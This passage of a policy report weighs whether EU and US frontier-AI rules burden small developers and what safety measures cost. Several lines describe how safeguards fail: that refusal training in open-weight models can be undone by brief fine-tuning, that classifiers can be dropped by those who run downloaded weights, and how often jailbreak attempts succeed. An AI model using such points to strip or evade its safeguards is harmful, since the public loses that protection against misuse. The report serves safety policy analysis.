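Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the most likely example of a young provider above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would cross the threshold if trained on 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral did not publish its token count, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion that year, and the same amount would put Large 2 at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral released the parameters under a research licence, so the model would not have qualified for the open-source exemption in any case. The later Mistral Large 3 has an open-source licence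 and 675 billion parameters, but only 41 billion are active, so it would need about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Mistral is also not a typical small provider, because it had raised more than a billion euros by the time it released Large 2 and could afford specialists that a volunteer project could not.

Cost alone will not keep small companies below the threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up can pay that, and the price falls as chips improve. The drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 companies depended on prices and techniques that keep changing, but the threshold in the Act stays the same unless the Commission amends it.

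### Developers below the line

A rule that does not bind small developers can still hurt them, because they depend on what larger companies publish. Some of Hugging Face's complaints about the third draft concerned this kind of harm. The second draft had encouraged companies other than SMEs to share their evaluations and related data, but the third discouraged it. This change makes it harder to carry out the remedy Hugging Face had proposed in December 2024, which was for small developers to use tests that others had built and checked.

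The third draft also narrowed what model makers had to tell the companies that build on their models. Information on energy use, the handling of personal data and certain evaluations would go only to the authorities. Hugging Face objected that downstream companies needed some of this information to know where they could safely use a model and what further tests to run. Without it, a small firm that adapts a model for hospitals might have to repeat work that the model's maker had already done. That extra work would result from secrecy, whichever risks the rules prioritized.

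Small developers also depend on open-weight models. If a large company decided against an open release because systemic-risk duties made it too troublesome, start-ups that would have fine-tuned the model would be unable to, even though they had no such duties themselves. It is hard to tell how much the final Code affects releases, because companies also keep models closed for ordinary commercial reasons.

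The third draft did make some changes that help developers who build on others' work. Hugging Face welcomed provisions to avoid repeating assessments for derived models, more testing guidance suited to the capacity of SMEs, and a process for regularly updating the Code. It valued the updates because they would let companies work on present concerns without guessing what the technology would look like years ahead.

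### The delay to the high-risk rules

Besides general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or decides who gets a place at a college. Providers of these systems must check training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules address discrimination where it affects people. They have no compute threshold and apply even to a five-person company that sells a recruitment tool, whether or not the tool is open source.

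The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can therefore enforce the duty to assess loss of control for at least 16 months before the Act's main rules against biased recruitment software apply.

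This sequence supports the critics' claim that regulation has put severe risks first, but it does not show that one kind of work crowded out the other. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were late and because it wanted to lighten their burden. The delayed rules and the severe-risk rules also apply mostly to different companies. A firm that makes recruitment software and trains no large model, for example, gained time from the Omnibus and had no new weapons testing to do.

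The rules that reach most small companies direct effort towards documented harms, and the EU postponed them partly to help those companies. The delay therefore creates a conflict between reducing small developers' costs and getting them to spend more on bias. An argument against testing for biological weapons can serve both aims.

Existing discrimination and data protection law covers part of the gap. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. CDT Europe had asked for the Code to list both of these documented harms as risks. The ban is separate from the Code and applies regardless of how much compute was used to train a system.

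### American thresholds

American laws on advanced AI generally set a compute threshold ten times the EU's and add a test of company size. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer". According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, such a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, chiefly to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

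California's lawmakers set these thresholds after objections. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the state attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

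New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has much the same thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the recent state laws with a federal draft of June 2026 and finds their main definitions largely aligned, including the figure of 10^26. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to the transparency rules of the other two states, but Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes it as covering only the very largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which Transformer takes as a sign that they do not expect compliance to be onerous. A network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many start-ups, opposed the bill.

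The leading bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It sets three tiers of requirements. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months, would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to have a licensed outside body assess its precautions. About five companies would probably be in the top tier.

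| Law or proposal | Compute line | Company size for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No condition |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | More than $500 million revenue a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | More than $500 million revenue a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months |
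| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | 10^25 | More than $500 million AI revenue or more than $1 billion AI research spending a year |

Apertus would need about sixteen times its training compute to reach the American threshold. Its developers would then have the basic duties, but the heavier ones would apply only if they also had the money of a large company. The federal draft of June 2026 protected small developers more, with a revenue condition even for the basic duties. The July bill removed that condition, which would have let a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell yet train the most powerful models with no duties.

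The American rules focus more completely on catastrophe than the EU's do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control. Biased hiring does not qualify at any scale. But the bill contains a version of the marginal risk test that CDT Europe wanted. It excludes dangers from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere, and it counts help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available.

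These laws probably redirect less effort than their definitions suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. As with the EU code, rules that copy what large companies already do redirect little of those companies' effort. Such laws also leave much other law in place. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier AI but explicitly spare others, including those on child safety.

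### David Sacks and the 10^25 line

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, has made the best-known American version of the small-developer argument. He accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules its competitors cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 he blamed the company for state laws he said were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, claiming that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wanted (Fortune, 2026).

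On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The next day Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, where he asks whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier.

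Sacks returned to the threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on Congress to act. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarizes Amodei's five proposed rules, which include compulsory testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve later ones. Sacks replied that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models now take to train. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that rules meant for those models would therefore reach the makers of weaker ones, and that established companies could absorb the costs more easily. His strongest example, quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that takes his side, is a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight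 model of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks wrote that such a start-up "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

Sacks has a point that if leading models take 10^27 FLOP to train, a threshold of 10^25 no longer identifies the frontier, and a great many models will eventually exceed it. But Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 would apply only to a developer that passes the compute threshold and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting these criteria. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that fine-tunes an open-weight model would fall outside the rules, however much compute was used to train the original.

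That answer depends on whether the draft bill kept the conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes them to the June framework rather than quoting them from the bill. CNA reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represented the framework's proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a reply to critics. The reply is reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. So the bill probably includes the conditions. If it does not, Sacks is largely right, and Anthropic is proposing something much broader than it says. The company has also said that it will revise parts of the draft.

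Even with the conditions, the rules could reach some companies that people call start-ups. Anthropic's framework applies to companies that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, so it would cover a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so the same laboratory would have only the basic duties until its revenue passed $50 million. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED thought that a handful arguably could, now that a competitive frontier model costs billions of dollars. These companies would be young, but they would not be so short of safety engineers that they had to choose between a bias audit and a weapons test.

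Sacks's "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because fixed dollar amounts catch more companies as the industry grows, and a software firm that passes $500 million in AI revenue may have adapted an open model rather than trained one from scratch. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the Commerce Department raise the thresholds, but not lower them, and by requiring a review at least every two years. Anthropic's draft would need a similar provision to meet the objection. Hashim criticizes the draft from the other side as too rigid, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

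Sacks's description fits the EU's law better than the bill he was attacking. A company with 60 employees and $10 million in revenue that releases an open-source model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under California's law or the FRONTIER Act, because the model is below their compute threshold, and none under Anthropic's framework, because the company is too small. In the EU, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, so the company would lose the open-source exemption and have to assess the risks of biological weapons and loss of control.

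The position reverses for fine-tuning. The EU counts only the computing power used for the modification and sets a high threshold for it. California's law and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model by a total that includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. On a broad reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model and has the basic duties. On a narrower reading, only the company that did the original training run is a frontier developer. Either way, the start-up would escape the heavier duties unless it met the conditions on revenue or spending. Congress could remove the doubt with a rule like the EU's one-third threshold, which would protect almost everyone who fine-tunes a model without exempting any of the companies that train the largest ones.

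## What safety measures cost and which harms each one reduces

A developer may pay for a safety measure once, once for each model it trains, or every time a customer uses the model. Small companies can usually afford a cost that grows with use, because they have less use to pay for. They have more trouble with a cost that is the same for every developer, such as writing a new test of what a model knows about viruses. Only some measures have public prices, and many of those prices come from organisations that developed the measure or want it used more widely.

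### Training data and refusals

Developers can filter text on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search picked out documents with at least two suspicious terms, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. The small model used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the main model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $7,200 at $2.50 per chip-hour.

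Filtering costs depend on the amount of text, while training costs also depend on the size of the model. With the same text and filter, filtering's share of the cost would fall below 0.1 percent for a model ten times larger and rise to about 6 percent for one with a billion parameters. The share is larger for small models, but the total they cost to train is small. Designing the filter is a fixed cost. O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of it by starting from WMDP, a shared set of documents and test questions on hazardous subjects that cost more than $200,000 to make.

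Filtering suits open-weight models because a user can't simply switch it off. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Developers of open biological models also favour the method, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

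Filtering training data has worked less well on hate speech. In two other studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not a general tendency such as toxicity. If they are right, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of one remedy for both hate speech and bomb-making instructions is weaker, because a company could run both filters on the same equipment and get little benefit from the one for hate speech.

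In refusal training, which comes later, the developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline. These can cover nerve agents, sexual images of real people or any other subject. Refusal training does little to prevent a biased ranking of job applicants, because the request to rank them is legitimate. Developers don't normally publish its cost separately. In open-weight models, a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo it.

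### Classifiers that watch a conversation

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks users' prompts and the main model's responses and blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic built one to prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In the company's tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But it added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and slightly increased how often the model refused harmless questions.

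Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company brought the extra computing down to about 1 percent. While a language model writes an answer, it produces internal calculations that it would normally discard. A very cheap test reads these calculations for signs of danger in every conversation, and only suspicious conversations go on to a more expensive classifier. The new system wrongly refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of use. (The conference paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold saving, but compares the system with a costlier intermediate version that Anthropic had built along the way. Against the original classifier the saving is about 24-fold.)

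A company that spends $1 million a year on running its model would have paid $237,000 for the original classifier and would pay about $10,000 for the new one. This cost rises and falls with use, so it doesn't burden small companies more than large ones. Developing a classifier may burden them more, however. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, a researcher thinks such classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build.

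A weapons classifier is also the clearest case of a measure that addresses only one kind of risk. It does nothing about biased hiring advice, which contains no forbidden words or subjects. Some of the engineering could be reused for other harms. Anthropic trained its classifier on artificial examples generated from written rules, and a company could write rules about requests for abusive images, for example, though it would still need new examples and tests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

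### Tests for bias and privacy

To test a model for bias, a developer might give it thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Computing is a minor part of the cost. A test of 10,000 pairs, with 1,000 tokens per application and a 100-token answer to each, would cost $450 to run with Claude Opus 4.1 and less than $3 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures use prices listed in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by a group that promotes sharing of test results.

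A broader set of tests costs more. HELM, a set of tests released by Stanford researchers in 2022, includes measures of bias and toxicity. Running it cost between $85 and $10,926 for each model that the researchers paid to use online. Later work found that 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking of models. A developer measuring bias in its own model may need more testing than that, because a small sample of test questions can rank models correctly and still miss a bias against a small minority.

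Privacy testing includes attempts to make a model repeat personal data from its training text. Neither privacy testing nor a full audit of a hiring tool has a standard public price. Most of the money for such an audit goes to specialists, and the computing is cheap. A company that skips bias testing because of a new weapons-related duty has therefore probably run short of specialists' time or managers' attention.

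### Tests for dangerous capabilities

These tests check whether a model could help with a biological weapon, break into a computer system or evade control. Their cost depends on whether the developer has to write them or only run them.

Running a safety test can be very cheap. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, puts the cost of two hacking exercises at $3.81 and $40.18 per attempt. The model succeeded in only 1.7 and about 4.2 percent of attempts, respectively, so a single success cost $224 and $965 on average. When successes are this rare, a test needs many attempts to detect them. A developer that tried the cheaper exercise ten times would most likely see no success and could wrongly conclude that its model was harmless.

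Longer tasks cost more to test because the model works as an agent that takes dozens of steps, each of which adds to the computing bill. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tasks once. Its tasks measure general ability, but tests for automated hacking or AI research use the same kind of agent. Results vary from run to run, and eight runs of everything would have cost about $320,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) prices a single pass of software-engineering tests at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and notes that a developer may want dozens of passes while improving a product.

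Writing a test is far more expensive. METR's essay estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, cost $400,000, and that LAB-Bench, a wider test of biology research skills, cost $2.9 million. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that for a harder version of one hacking test he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

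Models reach expert scores on most of these tests within months. After that, the test can no longer show that a model is safely below expert level, and somebody has to pay for a harder one.

### Trials with people

A model's high score on a virology exam doesn't show that a beginner using it could do the laboratory work. In 2025 Active Site, a research organisation, tested this with 153 novices, giving one group language models and the other only the internet. The novices spent eight weeks on basic tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. The models helped with some steps, but the trial found no significant effect on whether novices completed all three core tasks.

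The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year. METR's essayist, who helped run it, argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money and that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to the trial would cost little more. He wants such trials twice a year, which gives him a reason to present them as affordable, though the price he gives is specific. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a smaller pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that these studies take months to plan and are hard to do well.

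A human trial has the narrowest benefit of any measure here. Active Site's trial answered one question about novices in biology and provided no information about discrimination. Studying teams of experts would require an almost entirely new trial.

### Audits, security and incident reports

An outside audit can cover any harm for which the auditor has a standard and enough access. There is no public price for a full audit of a leading developer. Audits may also delay developers, and Axios found that developers limit the delay by giving some outside testers days instead of the weeks they used to give. Testers also often share one limited connection to the model. The public then bears part of the burden because the tests are less thorough.

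Security and incident reporting address both kinds of risk more fully. Access controls on a company's servers protect the model's parameters from a weapons programme and customers' conversations from a blackmailer. Spending on securing the parameters alone is narrower. It does little for a model that anyone can download, as CDT Europe objected, but an open-source company still has to protect any customers' data.

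To report incidents, a provider needs a way to receive complaints, someone to investigate them and a record of what went wrong. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a newsletter article, lists the Code of Practice's deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a provider can use the same staff and records to deal with discrimination. Meeting a two-day deadline means having somebody available at weekends, which costs the same however few customers the company has. Logs of how people use a model can also help with several kinds of harm, but they create a privacy risk if the company keeps too much.

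| Measure | Public price | How the cost grows | Harms it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | 0.83% of training compute for a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Design fixed; running it grows with the text | Weapons knowledge; little effect shown on toxicity |
| Refusal training | None | Mostly per model | Any harmful request with examples; not biased decisions |
| Weapons classifiers | About 1% of the compute for running the model; 23.7% in the first version | Development fixed; running it grows with use | Weapons misuse only |
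| Bias and privacy tests | $85 to $10,926 per model for HELM; none for a full audit of a hiring tool | Per model and per use | Discrimination, privacy breaches |
| Dangerous-capability tests | $200,000 to $2.9 million to build; from $4 per attempt to run | Building fixed; running it per model | The one danger tested |
| Human misuse trials | $1.9 million | Mostly fixed | Biological misuse |
| Outside audits | None | Partly fixed | Whatever the audit covers |
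| Security | None | Partly fixed | Both kinds |
| Incident reporting | None | Process fixed; investigations per incident | Both kinds |

The tests and trials in the table reduce harm only if the developer acts on the results by fixing the model or delaying its release. Most of the measures that reduce the widest range of harms have no cost figure, so nobody can yet calculate what share of a safety budget goes to work that addresses only one risk.

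### The same bill for a small budget

A measure that costs *F* for developers of any size takes up a fraction *F*/*B* of a safety budget *B*. The table shows this fraction for three prices. The price for agent tests is the leaderboard's average for one model, multiplied by eight for repeated runs.

| Item | Price | Budget of $500,000 | Budget of $5 million | Budget of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
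| Running nine sets of agent tests eight times | $36,000 | 7% | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| Building a virology test | $400,000 | 80% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Human misuse trial | $1.9 million | 380% | 38% | 0.38% |

The critics are right about small budgets if each developer has to build its own tests. A company with $500,000 for safety could write one virology test and have $100,000 left for everything else, including bias. Even its full budget would not pay for a human trial. But it could run tests that others have written and keep more than 90% of its budget, which supports Hugging Face's point about shared tests.

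When *n* developers split the fixed cost equally and each pays *r* to run the test on its own model, each spends (*F*/*n* + *r*)/*B* of its budget. Ten developers splitting a human trial this way would each pay $190,000, which is still 38 percent of the smallest budget before running costs. Splitting the cost by revenue or funding it publicly would help small companies more than an equal split.

Spending figures also understate the burden on a small team. Work that takes four people a year occupies 40 percent of a ten-person company. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) reports that start-ups' accounts still list engineers who answer regulators' questions under research and development. If a company moved its only privacy engineer to testing its models for weapons risks, its published accounts would probably not show the change.

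### Estimates of the cost of the AI Act

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the rules would add 6 to 10 percent to the investment in such a system, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Much of this is a one-off cost, so the burden could fall over time. The Commission was proposing the law and had an interest in a low figure.

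Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation arrived at a higher estimate. His centre is part of ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, and ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reproduces an account of the dispute. Mueller included the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for building and checking a product, which he said costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. Both can be right, since an established maker of medical devices has such a system and a new start-up often doesn't. An average over all companies would then understate the cost to the newest.

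Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which was neither selling a product nor defending a law, estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that. This agrees with the Commission's percentages only for a system that costs $6 million to $10 million to develop. For a $500,000 system, the Commission's range gives $30,000 to $50,000, while the German figure is more than the system cost to develop. Percentages are therefore a poor guide for small companies when much of the compliance cost is fixed. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites other upper estimates, of 17 percent of a system's total cost and €400,000. It uses them to argue for a new research field in automated compliance, which was a reason to choose high ones.

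Other researchers measured the cost against different baselines. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), a study of SMEs, used a similar calculation to the Commission's but replaced the market value of AI with companies' research spending. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the compliance cost for general-purpose models with the total investment in building one. The Future Society, a non-profit that favours regulating such models, based its analysis on a draft article that lawmakers later replaced.

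There is no comparable official figure for the Code's safety chapter. The Code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The prices above give a rough idea of what some components cost. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million in computing, on the assumptions used earlier. Filtering its data would add at most about $116,000 at the rate O'Brien and colleagues measured, and repeated agent tests would add about $36,000. If the provider ran its own human trial, that would add $1.9 million, or 14 percent of the computing cost. For a company with annual revenue of $10 million, the trial would take almost a fifth of a year's revenue. These sums exclude security, audits and most salaries, so they are not an estimate for the whole chapter.

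### What data protection law did to small firms

Because the AI Act is new, people who expect it to hurt small firms often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes studies of the GDPR's cost as the best available evidence on what such regulation costs. Frey and Presidente (2024) found that profits at technology firms fell by 2.1 percent. Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that firms stored 26 percent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because data is a small part of those costs.

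The average cost was modest but unevenly spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the heavier burden on small firms as the firmest finding, and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes one way this happened, citing Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's finding that websites used fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics after the GDPR. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained most. The review also cites interviews with 12 practitioners, suggesting that large organisations found compliance feasible but smaller ones might lack the resources.

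*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found small websites more vulnerable to a loss of use, but the effect did not change steadily with size. The paper treats this pattern as descriptive because the study could not fully separate the burden of compliance from differences in how well it could measure small and large sites.

The GDPR findings apply to some AI rules better than others. The GDPR covers almost any company that handles personal data, so it resembles the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and on copyright, which also apply to small companies. It is a poor match for the Code's safety chapter, which applies to only a handful of providers. Companies outside the chapter could still lose demand, as small suppliers did under the GDPR. For example, a hospital might prefer a model from a company that has signed the Code, even if the chapter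 doesn't apply to a start-up's model.

The studies also measure profits, suppliers and website visits. They don't measure whether firms cut other safety work to pay for data protection, so they don't test the critics' claim. The best evidence that regulation falls hardest on small firms comes from the GDPR, which addresses privacy breaches, a documented harm of the kind CDT Europe wanted providers to work on more. The larger estimates for the AI Act likewise concern rules on recruitment, credit and medical devices. Small companies have good reason to worry about fixed costs, but replacing weapons tests with equally detailed duties on bias would not remove those costs.

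### Ways to lower the cost

The simplest saving is to avoid paying for the same test twice. A leading developer, a university and an auditor often run the same tests on the same model, and each publishes only a final score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* proposes that they publish the full records in a common format, so that others can examine or build on them. It claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the known ways of shortening tests. The article gives no calculation for this, and its authors run the project that collects the records. But sharing is clearly valuable for agent tests, which researchers have shortened only 2 to 3.5 times without changing how models rank. *EarlyEval* instead predicts from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed, so that the tester need not pay for the remaining steps.

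Free software lowers the cost of the tools needed to run tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes Inspect, a program for running tests on many models, and a growing collection of compatible tests. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific work, builds on Inspect and adds a way to record what each test costs. A small team that uses Inspect pays only for computing and its own time.

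Governments can also pay for the tests. The EU's AI Office offered €9.08 million, divided into six contracts, for help with assessing general-purpose models, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the contracts cover particular risks: weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation and "sociotechnical risks". *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that a group led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, won the weapons contract and will give the Office threat models, tests and assessments of leading models. Hugging Face asked for something similar in 2024. The funding will help small providers most if the Office lets them use the tests. Sharing the weapons tests may be difficult, because a detailed list of questions could help an attacker.

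A company that adapts another developer's model can rely on that developer's tests if its own changes don't affect the results. Tests for weapons knowledge are likely to remain valid after further training on legal contracts, for example, because that training is unlikely to teach the model virology. It can weaken the model's refusals, however, so a quick check is still needed. Bias tests carry over less well because bias depends on how the company uses the model. A developer's general test can't show how a recruitment product treats applicants over 50 in Portugal. A start-up that adapts a model will therefore often have less to do on severe risks than on discrimination, the opposite of what critics fear.

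Automated compliance is the least developed option. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that people can't keep checking large, changing systems by hand, and that programs should detect and correct breaches as they occur. Such programs could plausibly check whether documents are complete or whether error rates differ between groups of applicants, but they could not determine how much pandemic risk is acceptable. The paper is a plan for a field of research, so a small company can't yet count on automated compliance to save money.

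The computing needed to reach a fixed test score also keeps getting cheaper, by an estimated 9-fold to 900-fold a year according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Testing at the frontier has still become more expensive, because newer models do more work on each task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that one common coding test now costs thousands of dollars for some models, and that such prices burden small academic groups. A small developer whose model is a year behind the leaders would benefit from the falling prices and could reuse tests that the leaders' models have outgrown, but one competing at the frontier would need the newest and most expensive tests.

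## How open-source projects do safety work

The calculations so far assume that a developer has one safety budget and that somebody decides how to divide it. Many collaborative open-source projects have neither. They rely on volunteers, university-paid researchers, grants, and computing time donated by companies or public centres. Contributors mostly choose their own tasks, and once a project has released a model, it has little control over how people use it. CDT Europe expected such projects to be among those hurt most by a focus on speculative risks, but its argument applies differently to them than to small companies.

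### Who can move from one risk to another

A manager at a small company can move the only safety engineer from a bias audit to a weapons test. A maintainer, the person who reviews and accepts changes to an open-source project, cannot reassign volunteers this way. Suppose a biologist offers to build a filter for virology text. If the maintainers decline, she will probably leave rather than work on hiring bias. If they accept, she brings most of the labour the filter needs. In the earlier formula, the safety budget grows by about as much as the new work requires, so work on documented harms barely falls.

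But when a rule requires a task that nobody volunteers for, the maintainers have to do it themselves or delay the release. Even the biologist's filter takes some of their time to check, and it takes computing power if the team trains a model to test it. In a collaborative project, one task can crowd out another by using up these shared resources. A maintainer who has five spare hours a week and spends three on the filter has two left to review somebody else's bias test.

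Grants can also be restricted to a purpose. If a foundation offers a project money only for research on biological risk, turning it down doesn't give the project more to spend on privacy. The foundation might have funded privacy work instead, however, and in that case the foundation's decision, rather than the project's, displaced that work.

Many open models are the work of one person. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025) that individuals contributed about 88 percent of the 456,545 ready-to-use models they examined on Hugging Face. About 86 percent of those projects had received no proposed changes from anyone else. Someone working alone has a single supply of time, so the critics' argument applies to that person much as it does to a company.

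### What developers write down

In a study presented at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Chakraborti and colleagues mainly examined model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model, its tests and its known faults. They started with the 700,072 repositories on the platform in June 2024, excluded those that were private or not ready to use, and scanned the remaining cards with a program that discarded placeholder text. About 15.9 percent of the models came with an evaluation, and 2.2 percent with a description of risks, biases or limitations.

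The researchers limited their main analysis to the 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. (The abstract has 7,902, apparently a slip.) Of these, 23.2 percent had an evaluation and 7.9 percent had a description of risks. The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with one factor while holding others constant, such as the model's size and the number of people on the team. Models with an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having a description of risks. The researchers call this "149.2% more likely", but the figure refers to odds, and a 6 percent probability would rise to about 14 percent.

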